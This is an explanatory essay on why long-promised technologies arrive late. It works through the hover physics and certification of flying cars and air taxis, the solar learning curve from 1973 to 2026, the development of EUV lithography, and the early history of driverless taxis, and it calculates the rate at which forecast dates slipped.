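An aircraft of 2,000 kg, about the weight of a large car, needs 19,600 newtons of thrust to hover. If its rotors sweep an area of 15 square metres at sea level, air moves through them at 23 metres per second, and hovering takes about 450 kW in the ideal case. Real rotors waste some power, and at 70% efficiency hovering takes about 650 kW. This is more than thirty times the power a car of the same weight needs to cruise at 110 km/h, which is less than 20 kW.

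Quadrupling the rotor area halves the power needed to hover, which is why helicopters have long blades. But a single 15-square-metre rotor is 4.4 metres across, wider than a traffic lane, and one with four times the area would be almost nine metres across. The Aerocar weighed only about 950 kg, but it would have needed about 210 kW to hover on 15 square metres of rotor, twice what its engine could produce.

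A helicopter turbine can easily supply this kind of power, but batteries are heavy for the energy they store. Jet fuel holds about 12 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per kilogram and an aircraft battery pack about 0.2, a ratio of 60. Electric motors waste much less energy than small turbines, which narrows the practical gap to perhaps a factor of 17. If batteries make up 600 kg of the aircraft's 2,000 kg, it carries 120 kWh and can hover for about ten minutes.

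Designers get round this by hovering only briefly and then flying on wings. If the wings produce ten times as much lift as drag and the propeller is 80% efficient, the aircraft needs only about 135 kW to fly at 200 km/h. After two minutes of hovering, the battery would last another 38 minutes. Keeping 20 of those minutes in reserve leaves a range of 60 km, which is enough to cross a city but not to replace a car. The EH216-S, a two-seat pilotless aircraft made by the Chinese company EHang, has no wings and depends on its rotors for the whole flight. It can stay up for about 25 minutes and travel about 30 km, according to Soha's *Taxi bay Trung Quốc sắp thử ở Hà Nội*.

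The energy bill is less of a problem, because people who can afford an aircraft can afford the electricity. The winged aircraft would use about 0.75 kWh per kilometre of cruising, which costs about 11 cents at 15 cents per kWh.

### Noise, skill, weather and somewhere to land

The hover calculation also shows why people wouldn't want a neighbour to take off from a driveway. Below the rotors, the air speeds up to about twice v, or some 165 km/h, which is faster than the wind in a weak hurricane. Rotors are also loud, although larger, slower ones are quieter. Khaled Al Awadhi, an official at Dubai's Roads and Transport Authority, told The National that the electric air taxi he rode in was quieter than a helicopter (*Dubai targets first half of 2027 for commercial air taxi launch*, 2026). He is not a neutral witness, because his authority is about to launch a service with that aircraft, but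 his claim could be checked with a noise meter.

Flying is harder to learn than driving, and mistakes are more dangerous. An American private pilot needs at least 40 hours of flight training, and more to fly in cloud, so a commuter with a basic licence would often have to drive instead. A driver whose engine fails can usually roll to the side of the road, but a pilot has to find somewhere to land. Private flying in the United States has about one fatal accident per 100,000 hours, while driving has about one per three million hours, assuming an average speed of 30 miles per hour. If Americans spent a tenth of their driving hours in private aircraft instead, at the present accident rate, they would have about 100,000 fatal aircraft accidents a year, compared with about 40,000 deaths a year on American roads now.

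A true flying car also has to pass tests as both a road vehicle and an aircraft, and its owner needs a driving licence and a pilot's licence. Each set of tests is demanding by itself, and their requirements conflict, since crash protection adds weight and an aircraft needs to be light.

### Hall's case against the regulators

J. Storrs Hall, a nanotechnology researcher, argues in his book *Where Is My Flying Car?* that physics was never the obstacle to flying cars. In his account, as summarized in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, builders had workable flying cars in the 1930s, but the Depression left people too poor to buy private aircraft, and then the war diverted the industry. Regulation later mostly ended private flying. Hall also blames lawsuits against manufacturers and a cultural turn against using energy, which he calls "green fundamentalism" and thinks held back energy-intensive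 inventions in general.

Robert Fulton built a flying car in 1946 and got it certified in 1950, but his backers pulled out over the seemingly endless expense of meeting government production standards. Moulton Taylor waited seven years after his Aerocar's first flight for a certificate, and as late as 1975 he was negotiating with Ford to mass-produce it. By Taylor's account, federal agencies stopped it "because everybody would have one" and the agencies could not handle the traffic.

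If Taylor reported this correctly, the officials expected demand that he had never found. Even with his 1956 certificate, he did not get 500 orders. This is a difficulty for Hall's argument, because Taylor had permission and a willing manufacturer more than a decade before the cultural turn that Hall describes. Sales of ordinary light aircraft also collapsed between 1946 and 1949, before most of the rules and lawsuits that Hall complains about.

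His explanation works better for the decades since. American production of light aircraft fell from almost 18,000 in 1978 to under 1,000 in 1994, and manufacturers blamed the cost of lawsuits. In 1994 Congress barred most suits over aircraft more than 18 years old, and by 2000 production had roughly tripled, which suggests that liability had held it down. But output was still only about a sixth of its peak, so either liability wasn't the whole problem or the law didn't go far enough.

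The United States has also tried having almost no rules for very light aircraft. Since 1982, anyone has been able to fly a single-seat aircraft weighing less than 254 pounds without a pilot's licence or a certified design, but flying them remains a hobby. This is not an entirely fair test of Hall's argument, because these aircraft may not fly over towns, which a commuter would need to do.

The reviewer had assumed that flying cars took too much energy to be feasible. The book persuaded them otherwise, but they still found its political argument the weakest part. Both judgments seem about right. The energy figures support Hall on feasibility, at least for an aircraft that burns fuel or uses a runway. His account of regulation helps explain why private flying became more expensive and improved so slowly after the 1970s. It doesn't explain why so few people wanted a certified flying car in the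 1950s, and lighter rules would not make an amateur pilot safer. Hall's own forecast avoids the safety problem by removing the pilot. He writes that robotic flying cars at least as fast as today's airliners could be commonplace by 2062.

### From flying car to air taxi

Most companies that now promise "flying cars" mean an electric aircraft that takes off vertically and carries a few passengers for a fare. Joby Aviation, a Californian company, flew its air taxi at Orlando's airport in November 2026. Centre for Aviation's *Florida DoT, Orlando Airport and Joby Aviation completes second 'flying car' test* (2026) still called it a "flying car", although it cannot drive on a road. Brooks describes a similar change in driverless cars, which people first imagined as family cars and now know as taxis.

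The new meaning makes the problem easier, because an air taxi needs no crash protection for the road and a professional can fly it. But an air taxi is much closer to a helicopter than to Taylor's invention, and helicopters have carried paying passengers over cities since the 1950s. Joby owns such a service, Blade. In the third quarter of 2026, Blade carried more than 44,000 people, about 480 a day, and brought in most of Joby's $55 million revenue, according to Asianet Newsable's *JOBY Stock Rises After Hours On Q3 Revenue Beat* (2026). That is no more than $1,250 per passenger. Electric aircraft may make such trips cheaper and quieter, and more people would then take them, but Joby's success would not mean that the flying car in the original sense had arrived.

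The best-known forecast came from Uber, which published a plan for city air taxis in 2016 and aimed to start paid flights in 2023. Joby took over the project in 2021 and aimed for 2024, then 2025, then 2026, according to Pravda.ru's *Летающие такси оказались бессильны перед бюрократией*. In 2026, Aviation Week's *Joby ‘On Track’ For Commercial Flights By Year’s End* reported that the company was still on schedule, but in November both Joby and its rival Archer Aviation moved their first American passenger services to 2027, according to AIN's *Joby and Archer Push eVTOL Passenger Flights to 2027* (2026).

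Between Uber's plan and Joby's latest date, the forecast slipped four years over a ten-year period, a slip rate of 0.4. Since Joby took over, it has slipped three years in a little under six, a rate of about 0.5. At that rate, an announced wait of one year becomes two. This is slower slippage than in the joke that fusion is always 30 years away, but these dates are for the first few paid flights, not mass use.

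Dubai's record is worse. In February 2017, the head of its transport authority said that an EHang drone would begin carrying passengers that July. In October 2026, Khaleej Times' *UAE flying taxis* (2026) still gave 2026 as the target for a service with Joby's aircraft. A month later, Al Awadhi told The National that the service would most probably start in the second quarter of 2027. The expected wait was about five months in February 2017 and about six months in November 2026, so over almost ten years the start date slipped by about a year for each year that passed, a slip rate of 1.

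### Air taxis at the end of 2026

By late November 2026 neither Joby nor Archer had a type certificate, the design approval an aircraft needs for routine commercial service in the United States. Joby is further along, having finished three of the five stages in the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) process. At the end of October it had done 83% of its work on the fourth stage, and the FAA had done 78% of its share. Joby has also begun the fifth. FAA pilots are due to start training on Joby's aircraft in the first half of 2027 and then begin the test flights that count towards the certificate.

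Joby's policy chief, Greg Bowles, said such testing typically takes six to 18 months, so if it starts in mid-2027, it would end between late 2027 and late 2028. AVweb's *Joby, Archer Push Initial Passenger Operations to 2027* (2026) notes that Joby has given no date for the certificate itself. Joby's plan to start passenger flights in 2027 relies on a federal pilot programme that allows some commercial flights before certification, once FAA pilots are flying the aircraft.

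Harjai and Rainey (2026) observed in *Air taxi operator to start demoing flights above LA* that when Archer announced its first landing site in Los Angeles in the summer of 2026, the air taxi on display arrived by truck. Archer has yet to do the hardest part with a pilot aboard, which is switching from hovering to flying on wings. Joby did this in April 2025. Archer must then log 50 hours of test flights before it can apply to demonstrate vertical take-offs to customers. It hopes to fly passengers at the 2028 Olympics in Los Angeles, but the FAA has not approved its design and it may still need zoning permits for its landing sites.

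Archer had not yet carried passengers in November 2026, although Planetizen's *Passengers in New York, California lift off in air taxis* (2026) reported that month that it and Beta Technologies had begun to. Archer's chief executive told investors the same month that he planned to be the first passenger himself, in 2027, and the company's first piloted flight in the Los Angeles area carried only the pilot and used a runway, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Flugtaxi über Los Angeles* (2026). Beta may have carried people, but the permit in question is for showing an aircraft to prospective customers, which is very different from running a taxi service.

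Two German companies ran out of money first. Lilium filed for insolvency in the autumn of 2024, after the German parliament declined to back a loan, and again in February 2025, when a rescue failed. Its aircraft used about thirty small fans for lift, so by the hover formula it needed much more power than an aircraft of the same weight with large rotors. Volocopter had planned to carry passengers at the 2024 Paris Olympics but made only test flights there. It filed for insolvency that December, and another company later bought the business.

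In China, EHang has all the certificates it needs but still can't sell tickets to the public. It set an introductory price of 299 yuan (about $44) for sightseeing flights, and by September it had made more than 5,000 pilotless passenger flights in the city of Hefei (闫, 2026, *Anhui looks to commercialize passenger eVTOL*). The final approval stalled after a serious accident in late June, which involved a piloted light aircraft rather than one like EHang's (吴, 2026, *商业化审批延后，亿航智能撤回全年营收指引*). EHang withdrew its revenue forecast for the year and described the Chinese regulatory environment as "more cautious" (EHang, 2026).

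This supports Hall's view that regulators can hold back a working aircraft, but it counts against his cultural explanation, since China has promoted this industry and its officials still hesitated after a crash. Dubai's government is even keener and wants to offer the world's first commercial service. It plans to start with two aircraft on one route between Dubai Marina and the international airport, a trip of under 10 minutes instead of 35 by road. If each aircraft carries four passengers and leaves the Marina once an hour, the service will take eight people an hour to the airport.

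## Solar electricity

Solar panels produce electricity, as fusion power stations would, and efforts to develop the two technologies began at about the same time. In 1954 scientists at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly, built a silicon cell that turned sunlight into electricity much more efficiently than earlier designs. Early predicted dates for cheap solar power were far too early, as they were for fusion, but cheap solar power did eventually arrive. In 2025 the world added more than 500 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity, according to *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (2026), a review by the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA).

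### The price target for 1986

In October 1973, as the oil embargo began, American researchers met at Cherry Hill, New Jersey, to plan a solar industry. They wanted factories that could make 500 megawatts (MW) of panels a year by 1985, at a price of $0.50 per watt of output in full sun. The government gave the job to the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which knew solar cells from its work on spacecraft.

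The project's final report, *Electricity from Photovoltaic Solar Cells* (Callaghan and McDonald, 1986), put the target at $1.07 in 1985 dollars. Large buyers in 1985 paid about $5, nearly five times as much. American factories made about 8 MW that year, less than 2% of the production target, and world production was about 16 MW. The government had moved the official date only once, to 1986, before it began dropping the targets. Still, the price of panels had fallen by a factor of 15 in a decade, and they converted a larger share of sunlight into electricity than the planners had asked for.

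Solar panels eventually reached the target price, which is about $2.30 in 2021 dollars. The average price in Gapminder's *Solar panel price trend* (2023) first fell below that in 2010, 25 years after the original date. The wait forecast in 1975 was ten years, but the actual wait was 35, as a constant slip rate of about 0.7 would produce.

Forecasts of when solar would compete with ordinary power stations did no better. In late 1977, JPL's Low-Cost Silicon Solar Array Project expected this "early in the next decade". Wolfgang Palz, who ran the European Commission's solar research, wrote the same year that cost-effective solar power stations could come in 10 to 15 years. Another forecaster told Congress in 1976 that solar would be competitive by 1986, and later admitted in Standard Solar's *What I got right and wrong 43 years ago before Congress* to being "off by about 30 years".

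By 1986 Callaghan and McDonald were hoping for competitive solar power stations in the 1990s, if the country made a new effort. If "early in the next decade" meant 1982 and "the 1990s" meant 1995, the date had slipped 13 years in nine. That is a slip rate of 1.4, high enough for the fusion joke to have fit solar power in 1986.

### Who bought expensive panels

Unlike fusion, solar had customers at every stage. Satellite builders bought cells in the 1960s because they had few other ways to power a spacecraft for years. On Earth, the early buyers needed a little electricity in places without a grid. The US Coast Guard put panels on navigation buoys, and pipeline owners used them to protect buried metal from corrosion. At the 1975 price of about $75 per watt, in 1985 dollars, a 20-watt panel cost $1,500, which could be cheaper than sending a boat to change batteries. Pocket calculators needed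 so little power that the price per watt hardly mattered.

The American government was another early customer. It bought panels in batches, setting tougher requirements for price and performance each time. According to Science|Business' *How cheap solar power could have arrived decades ago*, the Reagan administration cut the solar programme by 90% in the three years after 1981. By Gapminder's figures, the world's total capacity still grew from 13 MW in 1981 to 141 MW in 1988, and the price fell by more than half, then stayed at about $10 for three years.

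The next customers were households and investors who bought panels because governments subsidized them. Japan began subsidizing rooftop systems in the mid-1990s and by 2000 was installing more than 15,000 a year. Germany guaranteed solar owners a generous fixed price for the electricity they fed into the grid, and the world market grew thirtyfold. When Germany wound down its subsidies in the early 2010s, several of its leading manufacturers went bankrupt. Chinese companies, which could expand production faster and had a subsidized domestic market from 2011, took over the industry.

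Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, calculate that China accounts for about 0.05% of the fall in solar costs since 1957. The figure is small because they measure the fall in absolute dollars. If solar electricity costs 1 unit today, it cost 10 in 2005 and 10,000 in 1957, and they credit China with about half of the drop from 10 to 1. But that last drop made solar competitive, and by their figures panels would cost five or six times as much without China's contribution.

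### The learning rate

The learning rate is the percentage by which unit cost falls each time cumulative production doubles. The rule that this percentage stays roughly constant is called Wright's law. For solar panels, Our World in Data's *Solar panel prices have fallen by around 20% every time global capacity* gives a rate of about 20%. The cost after n doublings is then:

cost = starting cost × (1 − learning rate)ⁿ

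If cost falls 20% with each doubling of total output, ten doublings multiply it by 0.8¹⁰, or 0.107, so a tenfold fall takes slightly more than ten. Ten doublings multiply total output by 1,024. An industry that has made 1 MW of panels therefore has to bring its total to about 1 GW for the first tenfold fall, about 1,000 GW for the second, and about a million GW for the third.

Gapminder's prices make it possible to check the rate. The last column follows from the other two by arithmetic.

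| Year | Price per watt (2021 dollars) | Total capacity installed | Price fall per doubling since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | $115.28 | 0.5 MW | – |
| 1985 | $15.00 | 66 MW | 25% |
| 1995 | $7.43 | 489 MW | 22% |
| 2005 | $4.15 | 4.5 GW | 17% |
| 2015 | $0.63 | 224 GW | 29% |
| 2022 | $0.26 | 1,047 GW | 33% |

Between the first and last rows the rate is 25%, a little better than the usual figure, but it was not steady. From 2004 to 2008 world capacity almost quintupled and the price did not fall. Over the next four years the price fell by 77%. Someone who tested Wright's law on solar panels in 2008 could reasonably have concluded that it no longer held.

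Prices have fallen further since 2022, but they now depend heavily on where the buyer is. Chinese exporters were charging $0.106 per watt in November 2026, according to pv magazine's *China's TOPCon solar module export prices slip as makers clear low-efficiency stock* (2026). pv magazine's *US solar module prices face upward pressure* (2026) reported that American buyers were paying a median of $0.28 per watt early that year, largely because of trade rules. The Chinese price may also understate the long-run cost of making panels. SMM's *Inventory Replenishment and High Production Pressure Cause Module Prices to Loosen Again* (2026) found that most manufacturers were selling for little more than their immediate cash costs.

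### Could solar have arrived on time?

Callaghan and McDonald argued in 1986 that the technology had nearly met its target and lacked only scale. JPL had received about half the research money that the Cherry Hill planners recommended, and it estimated that a factory making 25 MW a year could sell panels at $1.45 per watt, or about $3.15 in 2021 dollars. That estimate looks optimistic, because in 2000 the world installed almost 190 MW, more than seven such factories would make in a year, and panels still cost $5.66 per watt.

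The learning rate suggests that the 1986 price target of $2.30, in 2021 dollars, was out of reach even with full funding. If production had doubled every year and reached 500 MW in 1985, as planned, factories would have made about 1,000 MW in total, almost 11 doublings from the 1975 figure. If the price had fallen 20% with each doubling, it would have been about $10. At 25%, the rate panels actually achieved in that decade, it would have been about $5. Better research might have closed some of the gap, but in practice reaching the target price took 40 times as much production as the planners expected.

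Buyers had spent roughly $90 billion on panels by the end of 2009, just before the price fell below the target. This total, estimated by multiplying each year's new capacity by that year's price, is about 65 times the research budget recommended at Cherry Hill and about seven times what private fusion companies have raised. The buyers got electricity for their money, so most of the spending was not a subsidy in the ordinary sense, but few would have bought rooftop panels without one.

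There is still a good case that solar could have come sooner. Gregory Nemet, who wrote a history of the industry, told Science|Business that the modern panel had basically been invented by about 1985 and mostly needed to be produced on a larger scale. In 1983 Palz had asked for at least 900 million European currency units, the forerunner of the euro, to build factories and subsidize buyers, while the Commission's solar research got a few tens of millions a year. If governments had spent as much in the 1980s as Germany did in the 2000s, solar would probably have arrived years earlier, though not by 1986.

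### Forecasts that were too pessimistic

Once solar began to spread, official forecasts started to underestimate it. Much of climate policy relies on integrated assessment models, which are computer models that combine the economy, the energy system and the climate. Baumgärtner and Farmer took about 570 projections by 13 of these models from the database behind the UN climate panel's sixth assessment and compared them with their own forecasts based on past cost trends. Several projections had less solar capacity in 2040 than the world already has. *Golden age* (Bush, 2026) puts the total at 2,000 GW in 2024, and the 2025 additions bring it to about 2,500 GW.

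The models were also pessimistic about cost, with 85% of the projections above the median of the trend forecasts. Much of this pessimism came from out-of-date starting prices. The cost of building solar plants has fallen by about 12% a year since 1975, so a five-year-old figure is nearly twice the current one. After Baumgärtner and Farmer corrected the starting prices, most of the projections agreed with their own forecasts, so the modellers' expectations about future costs had been reasonable.

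As evidence that trend forecasts have the better record, they cite a 2022 paper by Rupert Way and others, in which actual costs mostly stayed within the range the method had forecast. Farmer is not a neutral judge, because he helped write that paper and develop the method. But he also took a risk on the method in 2010, when he correctly predicted that solar would be cheaper than coal within a decade. He recalls that people thought it a "whacky prediction".

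Even so, a simple learning curve would have been too pessimistic about the 2010s. Capacity doubled 4.7 times between 2010 and 2022. A forecaster who knew this in advance and assumed that prices would fall 20% per doubling would have predicted a drop from $2.15 in 2010 to about $0.75, roughly three times the actual 2022 price of $0.26.

### When will output double?

A learning curve relates price to total capacity, so predicting when solar will reach a given price also requires future output, which nobody knows. Total solar capacity doubled about every three years from 1981 to 2001 and about every two years and two months from 2001 to 2021. If the price falls 20% with each doubling, a tenfold fall takes 31 years at the first pace and 22 at the second. The pace depends on subsidies, interest rates and the price of coal and gas, which the curve omits.

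One way around the problem is to assume that costs fall by a fixed percentage every year. This rule is known as Moore's law, after the similar trend in computer chips. It requires only past costs, whereas Wright's law also requires a forecast of production. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two methods on past data for many products and found that their errors were highly correlated. The two rules give almost the same answer because production usually grows exponentially while costs fall exponentially.

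This also makes it hard to tell how much the subsidies achieved. Making more panels may lower their cost through practice and larger factories, but cheaper panels also attract more buyers, and research can lower costs by itself. Baumgärtner and Farmer cite a study of the Second World War, when governments ordered weapons because they needed them, not because prices had fallen. Higher production did lower costs, but a simple trend over time predicted costs about as well as production did.

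Some parts of a power source may get cheaper while others don't. Wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year, but the other costs of building a wind farm, including installation, have not fallen, perhaps because bigger turbines are harder to install. Baumgärtner and Farmer therefore expect the cost of wind power not to fall below about $35 per megawatt-hour. For solar power, the costs of installation and other equipment have so far fallen about as fast as the cost of the panels.

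They expect solar electricity to fall to about $8 per megawatt-hour by 2050 if costs keep falling at their past pace, or $12 to $15 if the fall depends on production. Production cannot keep growing as it has, because at present growth rates solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036. Ten more doublings from today's 2,500 GW would mean more than 2.5 million GW of panels, over a hundred times the rate at which humanity uses energy. The decline in costs may already have slowed. PV Tech's *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US$44/MWh* reports that the average cost of electricity from new solar plants rose slightly in 2025, for the second year running.

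## Extreme-ultraviolet lithography for computer chips

Chipmakers use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography to print the finest patterns on their most advanced chips, including those that train AI models. Its development was more like that of fusion, which is still delayed, than that of solar panels, because one enormous, complex machine had to work well before anybody could make money from it. Solar panels have no moving parts, and their makers could practise on millions of them. According to *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024), the EUV machine has 100,000 parts from 5,000 suppliers and weighs about 180 tonnes. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells it.

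The Japanese engineer Hiroo Kinoshita presented the first images made with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light in 1986. The first products with EUV-printed chips went on sale in 2019.

### Droplets of tin

Lithography, like printing a photograph, uses light to copy a pattern from a plate, called the mask, onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical. Chipmakers repeat this dozens of times to build up a chip.

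The wavelength of the light limits how fine the pattern can be. ITRS's *Lithography* (2005), a chapter of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, the chip industry's joint forecast, gives the limit as:

half-pitch = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The half-pitch is half the distance from one printed line to the next. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus, and k depends on the factory's process and was about 0.3 for advanced chips at the time. The older machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm). With water between the lens and the wafer, they reach an aperture of about 1.35 and can print a half-pitch of about 43 nm in one pass. EUV machines use 13.5 nm light with an aperture of 0.33, which gives a half-pitch of about 12 nm. The wavelength is fourteen times shorter, but the lines are only three and a half times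 finer because the optics focus a narrower cone.

To make this light, the machine fires a laser at 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, each 30 micrometres across. The laser hits every droplet twice and turns it into a plasma that gives off EUV light. Air absorbs the light, so the process has to take place in a vacuum. Glass absorbs it too, so engineers use mirrors instead of lenses. The mirrors are made of alternating layers of silicon and molybdenum, and each one reflects only about 70% of the light.

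### Two per cent of the light

Those losses multiply:

share of light left after n reflections = 0.7ⁿ

Each mirror reflects about 70% of the light, so after eleven reflections, including one off the mask, about 2% (0.7¹¹) is left. Raising the reflectivity to 71% would put 17% more light on the wafer. But the light-sensitive chemical needs a certain dose, so the number of wafers the machine could print in an hour depended mainly on the power of the light source.

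ASML had expected the mirrors to be the hardest part. In *Making EUV*, a company history (Hofman 2022), Jos Benschop, who started ASML's EUV programme in 1997, said this worry faded once the German firm Zeiss showed it could make them. The light source then became the main problem. Benschop recalled that customers at one conference compared ASML's published targets for source power with the results and "practically crucified us".

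In 2009 the American light-source maker Cymer said it had shipped an EUV source capable of 75 watts. According to IEEE Spectrum's *I believe in EUVL, I do I do!*, Cymer thought this could lead to 60 wafers an hour, the minimum for the industry to adopt EUV. Several years later, when chipmakers were hoping to start using EUV in 2015, Paul McLellan of the industry site SemiWiki put the highest power achieved at 80 watts, so either the source had hardly improved or Cymer's figure had been optimistic.

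The power target had also risen. ASML eventually needed 250 watts to print 125 wafers an hour, or 2 watts for each wafer per hour, while Cymer's figures imply 1.25 watts. SPIE's *The road to extreme-ultraviolet lithography* had warned of this increase. Finer patterns need more power because light arrives in separate photons, and a line's edges come out ragged if too few land on it.

EUV machines did not have to process wafers as fast as the older machines, because each wafer needed fewer passes. VerWey cites an ASML estimate that a chip of the "7 nm" generation takes 9 steps with EUV or 34 with the older method. AnandTech's *EUV Lithography Makes Good Progress, Still Not Ready for Prime Time* put the older machines at 175 to 275 wafers an hour and ASML's first production EUV model, which shipped in 2013, at about 500 a day. By about 2016 a newer model had reached 1,200 a day at a customer's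 site, according to New Electronics' *ASML claims EUV sales technology progress*, although some development machines still ran at half the target power. The last column of the table is calculated from these figures.

| Machine | Wafers per hour | Steps per wafer | Machine time per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older method | 175–275 | 34 | 7–12 minutes |
| EUV, 500 wafers a day | 21 | 9 | 26 minutes |
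| EUV, 1,200 wafers a day | 50 | 9 | 11 minutes |
| EUV, 250-watt source | 125 | 9 | 4 minutes |

The comparison is rough because it leaves out the higher price of an EUV machine, and because the daily counts include breakdowns while the hourly ones don't. But it explains why a machine that could already print working chips in 2013 was of little use to a factory, and why more than doubling its output mattered so much.

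### Always eight years away

Kinoshita's first audience did not believe him. In the same year, American reviewers rejected a similar proposal from Bell Labs, saying that nobody would ever need to print silicon circuits with features as small as 0.1 micrometres. The most advanced chips now have features less than a tenth of that size.

The US government funded EUV research in the early 1990s but then cut the budget. In 1997 a group of companies led by Intel took over, committing $250 million to the national laboratories doing the work. The group wanted a factory-ready machine by 2004.

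Industry roadmaps show how the expected date changed after that. They define arrival as the first shipment of chips made in quantity and assume that the machines must be ready a year earlier, so the 1997 goal implies chips in 2005. ITRS's *Lithography* (2001) predicted that the older optical methods would fail at the 45 nm generation, due in 2010, and that chipmakers would then need EUV or a rival method that used electrons. By 2005 the roadmap gave 2010 as a possible date for EUV, but 2013, with the 32 nm generation, as more likely. In about 2011, Fudzilla's *Intel about to miss the boat on EUV* reported that Intel hoped to use it in the second half of 2015.

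| Forecast made | Chips expected | Forecast wait | Actual wait | Slip rate since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 2005 | 8 years | 22 years | – |
| 2001 | 2010 | 9 years | 18 years | 1.25 |
| 2005 | 2013 | 8 years | 14 years | 0.75 |
| About 2011 | 2015 | 4 years | 8 years | 0.3 |
| 2019 | Arrived | – | – | 0.5 |

EUV was expected to be eight years away in both 1997 and 2005, a slip rate of 1. Over the full 22 years the expected date moved back 14 years, a rate of 0.64. The rows are not strictly comparable, since they combine a consortium's goal, two industry forecasts and one company's hope. Customers predicted the date no better than suppliers did. In 2012 the head of TSMC's European business expected the problems to be fixed within two years, but the first products took seven years to appear.

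EUV was delayed partly by a lack of urgency. The roadmaps gave dates by which chipmakers would need it, but engineers kept postponing that need by extending the older method. They put water under the lens, then split each pattern into two or more passes. VerWey finds that this success made EUV less urgent in the early 2000s, but that by the middle of the decade the technical problems alone were enough to delay it.

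### What the sceptics got right

In 2005, a keynote speaker at the field's main conference predicted that "No one will ever print a wafer for profit with EUV." At the same conference, Pease (2005) argued in *Lithographic technologies that haven't (yet) made it* that a new technology must be ten times better than an established one to replace it. EUV was still performing worse than the older method, so he called continuing to pursue it "irrational."

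Pease also saw no prospect of anything displacing optical lithography in mainstream chipmaking within ten years. He was right, as EUV took fourteen. His rule that a replacement must be ten times better was less accurate, since ASML itself estimates that EUV cuts the number of steps by a factor of less than four.

In 2009 Chris Mack, a lithography expert, was so sure EUV was dying that he bet his Lotus sports car that nobody would submit a paper on it to the 2011 conference. EUV was still a leading topic there, but ElectroIQ (2011) reported that respondents to a poll at one session unanimously named it the industry's biggest challenge, and also the technology most likely to fail.

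McLellan, who thought EUV would "never work economically", calculated that one machine would need a couple of gigawatts of electricity. His other figures imply far less. If 80 watts of EUV light is 1% of the laser's output, the laser averages 8 kilowatts, and at his efficiency of 5% to 10% it draws 80 to 160 kilowatts. His estimate was more than 10,000 times too high, probably because he treated the laser's power during a brief pulse as continuous.

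He and most other sceptics were right about the missed dates and the weak light source, but wrong to conclude that EUV would never pay. A very complex machine can miss its dates for more than a decade, with a slip rate of 1 for much of that time, and still arrive.

### Why the machine arrived

Money partly explains the delay. At a conference in about 2000, Scott Hector of Motorola said that having EUV ready by 2005 would cost around 20 times what the industry had spent on an earlier generation of lithography. Semiconductor Digest's *Will lithography keep up with demand?* estimated this at roughly $10 billion, forty times what the American consortium had committed to the laboratories. The early dates were therefore probably too expensive to meet, as well as technically optimistic.

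The largest sums came later, from the companies that wanted to use the machine. By 2012 ASML was short of cash, and its last competitor in EUV, Nikon, had dropped out. Intel committed $4 billion, and Samsung and TSMC $1 billion each, in return for shares in ASML. ASML then bought Cymer for $2.5 billion to speed up work on the source. Even so, *Key decisions on EUV introduction delayed* (2013) reported that the customers had put off critical decisions by six to nine months and were preparing to use either method.

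Chipmakers had a strong reason to pay for EUV machines because the older method was nearing its limit. Engineers kept extending that limit, but each extension required more passes and masks and created more chances of a defect. A machine that removed most of those passes was worth buying even at a very high price. Suppliers quoted $15 million to $20 million for an EUV machine in 2001, and by 2010 the price was $120 million.

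The industry had also agreed on technical goals. Early researchers tried wavelengths from 4 to 40 nm before settling on 13.5 nm. The roadmaps set out the line widths, mask quality and chemicals that each generation would need, so separate companies could develop compatible parts. The 2005 edition warned that the industry could not afford to develop every component for several competing methods and should concentrate on one or two.

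Finally, ASML let others use the machine before it was good enough to sell in quantity. It sent prototypes to research centres in Belgium and New York State in 2006, and the New York centre made the first full-size test chips in 2008. Samsung received an improved version in 2010, and other customers got six more over the next few years. These machines were too slow for mass production, but chipmakers could use them to test masks and chemicals while ASML worked on the light source. Benschop described this as a constant exchange, in which results from one part of the process changed the others.

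### The rivals that failed

In 1997 an industry task force compared the methods that chipmakers were considering as a successor and ranked EUV fourth, behind methods using X-rays, electrons and ions. IBM and the Japanese company NTT had spent years on X-ray lithography before giving up, and Nikon ended its electron project in 2005. Lars Liebmann, a lithographer who had seen IBM's X-ray work, later said that EUV was less advanced than X-ray lithography had been when IBM decided X-rays wouldn't work. X-ray lithography was the closest precedent for EUV, which researchers had originally called soft X-ray lithography, but it was as misleading a guide to EUV as fission had been to fusion.

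These failures would not make a fair base rate, because the industry needed only one successor and the winner drew funding away from the rest. But they do show that a slip rate alone is weak evidence of whether a technology will succeed. The industry also planned to use 157 nm light as a step between the older method and EUV. According to McLellan, forecasters in 2003 expected the 157 nm method in 2007 and EUV in 2009. By 2005 they had delayed both dates by two years, a slip rate of 1 in each case. The industry soon abandoned 157 nm light, while EUV eventually went into production.

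## Driverless cars

In the 2010s, people imagined a driverless car that would take its owner anywhere while the owner slept. Nobody can buy one yet, but the public has been able to hail driverless taxis in parts of Phoenix since 2020, and by late 2026 they were available in 15 American metropolitan areas.

### From desert races to robotaxis

In March 2004 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle could drive itself fastest along 142 miles of desert track. The best entry got stuck after a little over seven miles. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and in 2007 six finished a 60-mile course through a mock town, among cars with human drivers.

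Google hired engineers from the leading teams and in 2009 started the project that became Waymo. In September 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said you could count on one hand the years until ordinary people could use driverless cars, which meant 2017 at the latest. Waymo opened its Phoenix service to the public in 2020, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund. Brin's date had slipped three years in the eight since his prediction, a slip rate of a little under 0.4. If the test is a service across a major city centre, which Waymo had in San Francisco by 2024, the rate is almost 0.6.

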